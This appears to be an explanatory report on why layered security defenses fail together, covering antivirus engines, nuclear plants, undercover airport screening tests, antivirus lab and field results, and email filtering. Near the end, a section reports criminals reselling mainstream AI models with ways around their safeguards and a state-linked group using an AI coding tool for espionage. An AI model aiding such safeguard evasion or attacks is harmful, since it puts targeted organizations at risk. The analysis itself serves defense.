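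None of the remaining 26 engines caught every file, but about 25% of pairs and 52% of groups of three did, counting a file as caught if any engine in the group flagged it. However, one file got past 14 engines on the same day. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) analyzed the same data further in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* and found that using two engines instead of one cut misses about tenfold on average. If the engines had failed independently at their individual miss rates, misses would have fallen at least 23-fold. A few files seemed as hard for the ten best engines to catch as for all 32.

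The engines' misses overlapped more on newer files. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, tested 922 files collected in August 2012. Each of the best 35 engines missed 1.3% or less, yet at least one file got past 31 of them. If the engines had failed independently, the chance that any particular 31 would all miss a given file would have been below 1 in 10^58. Fewer than 12% of engine pairs caught every file.

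These studies tested only the engines that compare files with known malware, while full antivirus products also watch how programs behave. Many of the files may have been altered copies of one another, and VirusTotal passes the files it receives to the antivirus companies, which makes later detection easier. The studies also used no harmless files, so they could not measure the false alarms that result from acting whenever at least one engine flags a file. Requiring a majority of engines to agree should reduce false alarms, but in the 2008 data, at most about 5% of majority-voting groups of any given size caught every file.

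Some antivirus engines are barely separate layers of defense. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 65 engines' verdicts on 14,423 files for over a year and found groups whose verdicts were highly correlated or even identical. Some engines appeared to be influenced by others. But Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, used 25 million VirusTotal reports to dispute the common view that copying is the main reason engines' verdicts correlate.

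Some malicious files are also harder to detect than others. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues examined about 635,000 malicious files in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024). On average, 77% of engines detected files from the dridex malware family, but only 39% detected files from the sload family. Adding engines brought diminishing returns after the seventh.

Results from VirusTotal, the largest collection with about 70 antivirus engines, suggest how far layering can go against new files. IMDEA Software (2023) reported that 600,000 files got past every engine when first submitted, though at least four engines later flagged each of them. These were 0.3% of all the files, including harmless ones, and roughly 0.7% of those that four or more engines eventually flagged. A combined miss rate of 0.7% is high for so many engines, and it is more than 5,000 times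 the 1.3 in a million needed against 8,000 attempts. The miss rate falls as companies update their engines, and a user with several engines is protected as soon as the fastest company catches up, but this helps little if the first successful attack is catastrophic.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long planned for common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. A reactor may have several pumps for the same job, but a flood, a defective batch of parts or a repeated maintenance error can disable them all. The beta-factor model, a simple way to allow for this, assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the others too. Suppose that a pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and that 5% of its failures have a shared cause. Two pumps would then fail together about once in 20,000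 times, instead of once in a million if their failures were independent. A third pump would barely improve on that, because the shared causes would disable it as well.

The same problem affects safety software. Knight and Leveson cite a shared fault found in tests for the Halden reactor project, and a report of shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disabled all three parts of a triple-redundant system. They point out that hardware designers don't rely on duplication alone. Designers also look for ways the copies could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures.

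Engineers use past breakdowns to estimate what fraction of failures several defenses share. The same approach applies to deliberate attacks, but the estimates may not hold, because the fraction can rise to nearly 100% once an attacker finds a common weakness.

### When multiplying is justified

The combined miss rate of several layers of defense is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate among attacks that got past the first, then by the third's among attacks that got past both, and so on. Using miss rates measured separately on ordinary attacks is a mistake, which a defender can avoid by testing each layer with the attacks that beat the earlier ones.

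Testers soon run out of attacks for such tests. A few hundred attempts are enough to show that a layer misses about 30% of attacks. But to be 95% confident that a whole series misses fewer than 1.3 in a million, testers would need to try about 2.4 million realistic attacks and see none succeed. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

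Defenders therefore have to rely partly on knowing why each layer fails. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is more reasonable when the layers work in different ways, so that an attacker would need a different trick for each. Disguising an order for synthetic DNA might fool the company that screens it, but would not help the resulting germ get through a mask. But a second baggage screener trained on the same images as the first may well miss the same unfamiliar knife. Layers that look different can also depend on the same thing, such as an administrator's password that lets anyone who has it switch them all off.

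Adaptive adversaries look for weaknesses that layers share because finding one takes less effort than finding a separate way past every layer. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, random inputs made two or more programs fail about once in 800 cases, but someone who knew the shared faults could have chosen such an input every time. Attackers can often search in private. Someone who buys several antivirus products can keep altering a file until none of them flags it. The defender never sees the failed tries, so the layers lose the benefit of detection that makes them effective in Lohn's second model.

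## What undercover tests of airport screening found

Defenders can use undercover tests, often called red-team tests, to look for weaknesses before attackers do. At airports, testers posing as passengers try to carry guns, knives or mock bombs through security. Because they know how many items they brought, they can calculate a miss rate. American investigators have also used undercover tests to see whether they could buy radioactive material.

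### How the tests work

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for screening at about 440 airports. Two of its offices test that screening, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Inspection office looks for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including vulnerability to threats that appear in intelligence reports. The Security Operations office checks whether officers follow the written procedures, and TSA staff at the airports carry out many of its tests. The department's inspector general, who is independent of TSA, runs separate tests.

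An undercover test counts as a failure if the item gets through, whether a machine, a procedure or a person was at fault. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which a metal detector went off, but the officers who then searched the tester missed the mock bomb. If tests were scored by counting alarms, this one would have been recorded as a detection.

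An undercover test measures the miss rate for the particular items and methods that the testers chose. It doesn't measure how often real attackers try. It also leaves out the false-alarm rate, so an airport could score well by searching everyone thoroughly, even if that made the lines very long.

### The results up to 2017

Between 2004 and mid-2016, the inspector general's office ran eight undercover audits of passenger and baggage screening. The department classifies the detailed results, so officials describe them only in general terms. John Roth, the inspector general from 2014 to 2017, summarized some of the earlier audits for the Senate. He said that in 2012, testers found that people without clearance could get unaccompanied access to aircraft and checked bags. In 2014, they found that checked-bag screening was no better than in 2009, although TSA had since invested more than $550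 million. TSA also had no process for working out why its machines had failed a test.

The best-known number comes from a leak. In June 2015, Fishel and colleagues reported for ABC News that TSA officers had failed 67 of 70 tests at airport checkpoints, citing unnamed officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. This is a miss rate of about 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 99%, assuming the tests were a fair sample of all the similar tests the auditors could have run.

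Officially, Roth (2016) called the results "troubling and disappointing" in *Frustrated Travelers* and gave no figure. The auditors had visited eight airports of different sizes, according to the House Oversight Committee's *TSA Security Gaps*. Roth described the findings as "consistent across every airport" (Fox News, *'Culture of complacency' at TSA?*), so the problem was not confined to one or two badly run checkpoints. He told Congress that technology, procedures and people had all failed, and that "We found layers of security simply missing" (Nextgov, *TSA's Security Screening Is Worse Than You Even Imagined*, 2015). Multiplying the miss rates of several layers to estimate how often an attacker gets past all of them gives too low a figure if one layer is missing, because that layer's miss rate is actually 100%.

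TSA responded with retraining and a list of 22 major corrective actions. A year later, 21 were still open, though Roth was satisfied with the agency's effort and said it was examining its failings honestly "for the first time in memory". Checkpoint lines grew in 2016. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, attributes this to the reforms that followed the leak, while Roth blamed earlier budget decisions that had left TSA with fewer screeners for more passengers.

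The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. An anonymous source familiar with the classified report told ABC News that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). The official statement mentioned only eight recommendations and vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

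The 2017 figure is much weaker evidence than the 2015 one. The reporters suggested it, the source agreed only that it was close, and nobody disclosed how many tests it was based on. The source called the result an improvement on 2015. If both figures are about right, the share of test items that screeners stopped rose from 4% to around 20%. Some of that rise could be due to different items and methods. In *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the inspector general's office told Congress that it had found vulnerabilities in all four undercover tests it had conducted since 2014.

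These miss rates are far higher than those in laboratory tests. Screeners in the X-ray experiment by Sterchi and colleagues missed 21% of familiar prohibited items, but they only had to judge X-ray images. Officers in undercover tests also have to run body scanners, search people and follow procedures, and they may have worked for years without meeting a bomb. The undercover tests reflect only American equipment, training and rules, so the rates may not apply to airports in other countries.

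### How TSA chose its tests and what it fixed

TSA runs far more tests than the inspector general, but many of them have been unreliable. GAO analyzed about 12,000 tests that TSA's Security Operations conducted in the 2017 fiscal year and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. To check the quality of tests run by local airport staff, TSA sent headquarters staff to run the same tests. The local results for checkpoints did not meet TSA's quality standard.

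One reason is that officers often knew about the tests. *Aviation Security* (Johnson, 2019), testimony by a GAO director, describes tests at one airport in which officers found the hidden item while the TSA official who coordinated the tests stood at the checkpoint. Officials at that airport said the coordinator was routinely there. At another airport, an officer said colleagues could often recognize a test because local officials always used the same bag.

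An earlier comparison suggests that this makes pass rates too high. TSA hired contractors to repeat its tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse against the contractors than they had against local testers. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high, according to the GAO findings that Zenko quotes. Some airports had struggled to find testers whom the officers would not recognize. Running more tests of this kind cannot correct the error, because all of them may have the same bias, so 70 tests that officers did not expect give a better estimate of the miss rate than 12,000 that they could anticipate.

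Test results also depend on which threats are tested. Inspection chose its tests using TSA's assessments of the main threats. GAO found that Security Operations relied largely on its managers' judgment, and the items it used at checkpoints in 2017 did not fully match the threats in TSA's main risk assessment. Officers could therefore have scored well against items that attackers were unlikely to bring. TSA changed the method in April 2019 to test more likely threats more often.

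TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses its testers found. In 2015, the agency set up a process for dealing with weaknesses that affected the whole system. Inspection submitted nine, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, TSA had taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. By June 2019, according to Johnson, TSA had closed one, two years after Inspection submitted it, because an office had changed its policy. The other eight had been in progress for 13 to 39 months. TSA officials said that fixes involving new technology take time and that Inspection helps with interim measures. Also in June 2019, at GAO's urging, the agency set deadlines for key steps.

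The longer a weakness goes unfixed, the more time an adaptive adversary has to find it. All nine of TSA's weaknesses went unfixed for more than ten months. That is twice as long as defenders had between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of a comparable open model.

### Shoes, scanners and badges

The most recent undercover tests with any public findings took place in 2025. That July, Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, ended the rule requiring passengers to take off their shoes. On August 26, the inspector general sent Noem an urgent letter about a finding from tests at checkpoints, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. The department then gave only 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, access to a key finding, as CBS News' *A security warning, buried*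 reported in March 2026.

No miss rate for these tests has been released or leaked. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the classified report, reported that some of TSA's full-body scanners cannot scan shoes, as quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*. The department and TSA called the report misleading and said they had taken all the recommended steps. They also cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the new policy had not made airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Outsiders cannot tell what those tests prove without knowing how many of them officers failed and whether the officers had been warned.

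Noem testified that the department had carried out all of the recommendations. In a memo of March 4, 2026, the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth's office published a letter demanding that TSA bring back the old rule until new tests showed that the agency had fixed the problem. According to the letter, TSA's acting head had testified to reading the report in November 2025 and agreeing with it.

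There is similarly little public evidence of how much new baggage scanners have lowered the miss rate, because the results of undercover tests are secret. Lawmakers responded to the 2017 results by calling for scanners that show bags in three dimensions, which makes dangerous objects easier to spot. TSA later installed 300 such scanners that did not meet its speed requirements, according to HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*.

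Even a perfect checkpoint would not stop an attacker who has another way in, such as an airport worker's security badge, which gives access to restricted areas. Airports are supposed to wait until TSA has vetted a worker before issuing a badge. A November 2026 inspector general audit found that TSA had failed to enforce this rule at about 20 airports (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). The audit reviewed records, so it shows how vetting worked in practice but not what share of attackers the vetting would miss.

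Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) describes an airport that gave a worker a badge in November 2023, before TSA had finished its checks. In December, TSA sent the airport a notice not to issue the badge, but the airport did not cancel it until May 2024, after the worker had held it for 177 days. TSA objected because it could not confirm the worker's right to work in the United States. The audit did not establish that the worker was a criminal or a terrorist, but the airport could have ignored a notice about someone dangerous in the same way.

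The auditors examined 4,658 inspection records from 2021 to 2024. TSA often failed to check whether airports had corrected their mistakes, and some violations lasted up to 1,082 days. It warned some airports or asked them for improvement plans, but fined none. The weakness dated back to at least 2015, when Roth reported that TSA could not be sure it had properly vetted all workers with access to secure areas.

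### Whether the tests were too hard

TSA has argued that its testers are better than real attackers. John Pistole, who then ran the agency, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists". He said they knew exactly how screening worked and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. If so, the tests overstate what a real attacker could do.

Pistole was talking about TSA's own red team. The 2015 failures came from tests by the inspector general's auditors. Zenko reports that Roth said these auditors had no "specialized background or training". Fishel and colleagues instead described them as red teams setting out to beat the system. In testimony quoted in emptywheel's *TSA Security Still Not Secure*, Roth said the auditors had tested "the system as a whole" under real-world conditions. He also warned that it would be "misleading to minimize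 the rigor of our testing", according to 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*.

Roth's argument is the stronger one for the 2015 tests. Auditors without special training are a reasonable stand-in for an attacker who has prepared with some care, though they may have learned about screening from their work. They also had less to fear from being caught than a real attacker, who may be nervous enough to attract attention or make mistakes. No published test measures how much difference that makes.

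The checkpoint would still not be near-perfect even if real attackers got through only a tenth as often as the 2015 testers. It would miss nearly 10% of them, so the chance of at least one success in a year would stay within 10% only if there were no more than one attempt. If there were 8,000 attempts a year, more than 760 would get through.

A better reason for caution is that the figures are old. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), aviation professor Jeffrey Price points out that technology and procedures have changed, and he wants more recent tests. The 2015 and 2017 results are good evidence that a large and expensive defense can miss most of what it is meant to detect, but they don't reliably indicate the miss rate at American checkpoints today.

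### Why there are so few attacks

The United States has gone 25 years without another attack like those of September 11, 2001, even though checkpoints missed most of the weapons in the tests. If attackers had got past screening as often as the 2015 testers, and their bombs had always worked, a single attempt would have had a 96% chance of success. Even if half of the bombs had failed to go off, the chance of five attempts passing without an explosion would have been only 4%. The long period without bombings therefore suggests either that very few people tried with a working bomb or that real attackers were much easier to stop than testers.

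Such attempts must be rare, given the number of passengers. TSA was screening about 2 million people a day in 2016, or roughly 730 million a year. If one passenger in 100 million had carried a bomb, there would have been about seven attempts a year, and at the 2015 miss rate nearly all of the bombs would have got on board. TSA finds thousands of prohibited items each year, but these don't show how many attempts there were because, as Rahmanan notes, nobody knows how many of the finds prevented an attack.

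Checkpoints may deter some people who would otherwise attack an aircraft. The best evidence is from the early 1970s, when hijackings were common. The government made screening of all passengers and bags compulsory in January 1973, and hijackings of American airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Price argues that even the primitive screening of that time deterred hijackers. Other things may have contributed to the fall, and many hijackers wanted to make demands and survive, so they had more to lose from being caught than a suicide bomber has. Screening can also lead attackers to choose a different target, such as a train station or a concert.

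Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a checkpoint can deter people even if it would probably miss them. Keeping test results secret may help maintain the belief that screening works. But the failure rates leaked in 2015 and 2017 were widely reported, and no attack on the scale of September 11 followed. This is some evidence that not many capable attackers were holding back only because they expected screening to catch them.

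Other layers protect aircraft even when a weapon gets past the checkpoint. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. The September 11 hijackers took control by entering the cockpit. Passengers had generally been told to cooperate with hijackers, but those on United Flight 93 learned what was planned and resisted. The checkpoint still fails when it misses a knife, but that knife is now much less likely to let a hijacker use the aircraft as a weapon. In the earlier formula, the doors lower c, the share of successful attempts that become catastrophes, without changing the miss rate.

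Price thinks Schneier relies too much on passengers, who may not realize that a hijacking is happening and might face guns or explosives. A locked cockpit door does not stop a bomb in the cabin. Intelligence agencies may catch some plotters before they reach the airport, but Roth told the Senate that in the vast majority of cases the agencies had not known of the people who committed terrorist acts, or had misjudged them. He concluded that there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint". He also found that TSA had sent randomly chosen passengers through faster, lighter screening without assessing their risk, and that the extra precautions meant to make up for this were often missing.

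An attacker also has to make a bomb that works, which undercover tests do not measure because the testers carry fakes. In December 2001, Richard Reid got explosives past a checkpoint and onto a flight to Miami in his shoes but failed to set them off. According to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, he would probably have killed all 197 passengers and the crew if he had succeeded. One case cannot show how often bombs fail, but it does show that an attack can fail even after a checkpoint misses the bomb.

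Not all of these protections would survive if dangerous capabilities spread. Cockpit doors would be just as strong, and people without a motive to attack would not gain one. But if more people with a motive could build a working device, more of them would bring one to the checkpoint, and the checkpoint's miss rate would matter far more than it has so far.

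## Antivirus scores in the laboratory and infections in use

Airport testers can carry only a limited number of fake bombs through checkpoints, so estimates of how many get missed are uncertain. Laboratories can test antivirus software on thousands of real malicious programs and count how many do harm. In 2026, the best products let through about 2 in 10,000. But when researchers followed 50 people using their own laptops, the antivirus product missed several times as many threats as they had expected from laboratory tests.

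### How antivirus software recognizes malware

The oldest method is to compare files with signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that somebody has already analyzed. Signatures work well on copies of known malware but poorly on anything new. Antivirus companies therefore added behavior monitoring, which tracks running programs and blocks changes typical of malware. They also added reputation systems, which rate a file or web address by its history. Modern products combine these methods and rely heavily on the companies' servers, which gather reports from millions of customers' computers.

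The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, measured how much the later steps add. The average product recognized 91.2% of malicious files when it scanned them offline and 96.8% when it could consult its maker's servers. The laboratory then ran the files that the scans had missed, so that each product could react to their behavior. This raised the average share of all files stopped to 99.79%, so the last step missed only about 7% of the files that had got past the scans.

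### Laboratory scores in 2026

AV-Comparatives ran this test in March 2026 on 20 products for home users. It used 10,000 samples of recent, widespread malware and grouped similar variants so that no single program would dominate. Each product ran with its default settings and latest updates on an up-to-date Windows 11 computer. The laboratory recorded a miss unless, within a set time, the product prevented or reversed every change the malware made. As in the undercover airport tests, an alarm alone did not count as a stop.

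F-Secure's and TotalAV's products did best, each missing 2 of the 10,000 samples, and Trend Micro's did worst, missing 91. The products also wrongly flagged between 2 and 54 harmless files. A product can stop more malware by blocking files on weaker evidence, so AV-Comparatives lowers its awards for products with many false alarms. Strictness does not explain the whole ranking, because Kaspersky's product missed 3 samples and had 2 false alarms, while Panda's missed 83 and had 54.

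AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tested 16 home antivirus products in May and June. They stopped an average of 99.9% of 224 new malware samples from the web and email, according to its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026). Against 11,772 samples of widespread malware discovered in the previous four weeks, the average rounded to 100%. The products wrongly flagged an average of 2 out of 1.2 million harmless files, while the airport screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' experiment had a false-alarm rate of 9%. Antivirus software can examine every file on a computer because it interrupts people with so few false alarms.

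Perfect scores are common. AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026) reports an average of 100% for 11 products against 334 samples. But a product with a real weakness can get a perfect score on a small test by chance. If a product stops all 224 samples in a test, its true miss rate against similar malware could still be as high as 1.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The last column of the table gives this limit for each test.

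| Test in 2026 | Products | Malware samples | Average stop rate | Miss rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files at least a month old, March | 20 | 10,000 | 99.79% | 0.03% |
| Widespread recent malware, May and June | 16 | 11,772 | 100% (rounded) | 0.03% |
| New malware from the web and email, May and June | 16 | 224 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Malware hosted on websites, March | 11 | 334 | 100% | 0.9% |

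These limits apply only to malware like the test samples. AV-Comparatives (2026) warns that a product with a 100% score will not always protect against every threat on the web, because the score covers only the widespread malware in the test.

The tests are more useful for ranking products. The difference between 2 and 91 misses in 10,000 is far too large to be luck, though the difference between 2 and 9 might be. AV-Comparatives puts all 14 products with 2 to 9 misses in its top group. Some of the 20 products also share an engine, since there are only about 13 different engines among them. Weaker products do appear in other tests, such as AV-TEST's *The best security solutions for Windows 11*, where some stopped only 91.7% or 96.2% of the samples in parts of the test.

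Scores also depend on how fresh the malware is. AV-Comparatives runs a second test, the Real-World Protection Test, with malware from live web addresses. *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) reported that 7 of 20 products earned its highest award. A user in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) said that Microsoft Defender stopped 99% of the 400 cases and ESET stopped 98.5%. Each product had missed only 7 of the 10,000 older files in March. If the forum figures are right, Microsoft's miss rate was about 14 times higher against live threats and ESET's about 21 times higher, although these ratios are based on only four and six misses in the live test.

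### A trial with 50 laptops

Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*, tested antivirus software much as doctors test a drug, by giving it to people and following what happened to them. Fifty people recruited on a university campus in Montréal each used a laptop for four months between October 2011 and April 2012. Every laptop had the same Trend Micro antivirus product and software that recorded how the participant used the computer. The participants bought the laptops at a discount, so that they would treat them as their own, and got their money back if they attended every study session. Once a month, the researchers searched each laptop for threats that the product had missed.

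Over four months, the product detected threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38%), and the researchers found threats it had missed on 10 (20%). Some laptops had both, so 23 participants encountered at least one threat. Most of the missed threats were fairly minor, such as toolbars and advertising software that changed the browser's home page or redirected searches. The worst was a fake antivirus program that shut down other applications and asked for payment details.

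*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the product in the same trial detected 95 distinct threats and missed 20, a stop rate of 83%. Twelve of the missed threats were merely unwanted programs. If those do not count as malware, the product missed 8 threats and stopped 92%, and 12% of the participants had an infection. At about that time, two laboratories gave the same company's software scores of 98% and 99%. At a 98% stop rate, the product would have missed about two of the threats in the trial.

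The trial was small, and one participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. Without those, the stop rate would be about 77%, assuming none of the misses happened on that person's laptop. Several months later, the researchers used the same product to scan the 19 missed files they had recovered, and it still flagged none of them. This suggests many of the misses came from a disagreement about what counts as a threat, which faster updates would not have fixed.

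The true miss rate could also be higher than 17%, because the researchers could count only the misses they found. For example, the fake antivirus program disappeared before they could examine the laptop, and they learned of it because the owner had called them. Trend Micro paid for part of the research, but the results were not favorable to its product.

### Infection rates among larger groups

Two larger surveys from the same period also found many infections on protected computers. SurfRight, a security company, scanned 107,435 users' computers over 55 days in 2009. It found infections on 32% of the protected computers and 46% of the unprotected ones, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report. This comparison may make antivirus software look weaker than it is, because it comes from a vendor whose scanner looked for what other products had missed, and because people who already suspected an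 infection were more likely to run the scan.

In 2010, 31% of users told Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, that they had had a virus infection in the previous 12 months, although 84% of those users had some kind of security software. Reported infection rates ranged from the low twenties in Germany and the Netherlands to 40% or more in many Eastern European countries. Such reports can be wrong in both directions, because some people blame a virus when their computer is just slow and others don't notice a real one. In the Montréal trial, eight of the reports linked to missed threats mentioned strange behavior and seven did not.

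Both surveys are more than 15 years old, so they are weak evidence of how many computers are infected today. Researchers have since used records from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which cover millions of Windows computers. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues describe one such study, which compared antivirus products and found that their performance varied significantly with the user, the environment and the type of malware. If so, no single stop rate for a product applies to everyone who installs it.

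### Why products do worse in use

Laboratories can test only with malware that somebody has already found. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples for its March test at the beginning of February, so antivirus companies had about a month to learn to recognize them. In AV-TEST's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, the reference samples had been circulating for days, and antivirus companies should already have known them. The laboratory miss rate is therefore best read as a minimum, because a product that misses 91 of 10,000 month-old samples is unlikely to do better against new malware.

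Attackers can also check new malware against antivirus products before they release it. If a product would stop 99% of the malicious programs that attackers write, but they release only the other 1%, it will stop none of the released programs, at least on the first day. AV-Comparatives notes that companies keep part of their detection on their own servers to make it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly. Nobody publishes a count of the malware that attackers tested and held back, so it is unknown how much this testing reduces the protection that products give in use.

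SurfRight also found up-to-date antivirus software on only 73% of the computers it scanned. A product that stopped 99.79% of malware but ran on only 73% of computers would stop about 73% of attacks aimed at computers at random. The share of computers with protection has probably risen since 2009, because Windows now comes with Microsoft Defender, but an intruder inside a company's network needs only one unprotected computer.

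Users can also defeat a product's protection. AV-Comparatives gives a product half credit when it leaves the decision to the user and the wrong choice would let the malware make changes. No product in the March test lost points this way, so the scores include no user error. In the Montréal trial, between 4% and 11% of participants each month said they read the product's warnings but did not follow its suggestions. Another 4% to 16% closed the warnings without reading them.

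Skill with computers did not protect the participants. Those who had set up a home network, created a web page and installed an operating system had about five times the odds of encountering a threat as other participants, though the sample was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 30. Heavy network use and file sharing were also associated with more attacks, which suggests that risk depended more on how people used their laptops than on their knowledge of computers.

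Some intruders use no malware. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may do all the damage with programs employees use every day, leaving a file scanner nothing to find. Others use malware but nothing new. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up When It Matters* (2026) reports that the Iranian-linked hackers who breached the medical device maker Stryker in March 2026 did not need a sophisticated zero-day exploit, meaning an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

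Laboratories have added tests that resemble such intrusions more closely. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) describes a mix of live threats from the web and email and targeted attacks using well-established techniques. In September, 11 of 14 business products passed a tougher test, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), but this does not indicate what share of intrusions they would stop at a real company. The laboratory MRG Effitas says in AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026) that "no endpoint is immune to attack", where an endpoint is a device such as a laptop.

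### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

According to AV-Comparatives, Anthropic disrupted a state-linked group in September 2025 that had used the company's AI coding tool, Claude Code, to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign. Ordinary criminals seem to use the same models as everyone else. ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor, examined websites selling criminal AI services and found that most either resold access to mainstream models, sometimes with a way around their safeguards, or took the money and vanished. It called criminal models trained from scratch "vanishingly rare". If that is right, AI companies can cut off some of these services.

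The largest measured jump is in writing exploits, which are attacks that use a known software flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of test tasks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). AISI found that the same model, when told to, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take human professionals days.

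It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations that Epoch AI examined, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools.

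Epoch AI concluded that if such a model became widely available, software companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Such a model has since become widely available with the release of the open model GLM-5.3.

Antivirus software helps with only part of this problem. An exploit can let an attacker into a computer even if the user opens nothing suspicious, though the software may still stop whatever the attacker installs next. AI could also make it easier to write new malware, and month-old samples represent new malware poorly. The 2026 laboratory scores are close to 100%, but they might be about the same even if AI had made new malware considerably harder to stop.

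### How small risks add up

Even a very low miss rate leads to infections if people meet malware often enough. If a product misses 0.5% of threats, the chance of at least one infection in 200 exposures is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other miss rates, including the lowest (0.02%) and the average (0.21%) in AV-Comparatives' March test.

| Miss rate | 10 exposures | 200 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
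|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 34% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume independent outcomes, so they are too high for someone who keeps meeting the same malicious program.

In the Montréal trial, 50 people met 115 threats in four months, or about seven per person per year. At that rate, one person would take 29 years to meet 200 threats, but an office of 29 people would meet that many in a year. A company with 1,000 employees would meet about 6,900 threats a year. At a 0.5% miss rate, about 35 would get through, and even at 0.02% the company could expect one or two.

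Companies can tolerate a few infections a year, because they can usually clean the computers and restore the files from backups. But if there were 8,000 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, the best laboratory miss rate of 2026 would be about 160 times too high to meet the 1% target.

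## How much spam and phishing gets past email filters

In a May 2026 test, most of the commercial email filters missed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 bulk messages they should have stopped. Most such mail is spam, unwanted messages that usually advertise something. Some is phishing, which tricks people into giving away a password, installing malware or sending money. Filters probably miss a larger share of phishing emails written for one particular person or company, but there are no good figures for how much larger.

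### How filters sort email

Mail providers record how much spam each internet address has sent, and many share blocklists of the worst addresses. They also check whether the sender is genuine, using three standards described in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024). An organization can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), sign its messages digitally (DKIM), and tell recipients what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC). The checks expose forged senders, but a criminal can pass them by using a hijacked account, and many honest senders don't pass. In January 2020, only 30% of the clean emails that Luo and colleagues examined passed DMARC, compared with 10% of the phishing emails.

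Software trained on past mail then scores the wording, links and attachments. Google's classifier can use thousands of signals in each email, according to CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019), so one suspicious phrase does not necessarily get a message marked as spam.

Users' reports help correct the filter's mistakes. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that collected reports from over 21,000 employees, who flagged 918 real phishing emails in five months. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. The company could have detected each campaign soon after it began. About 82% of the reports were of harmless mail or ordinary spam, but a second filter removed most of those, leaving the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand.

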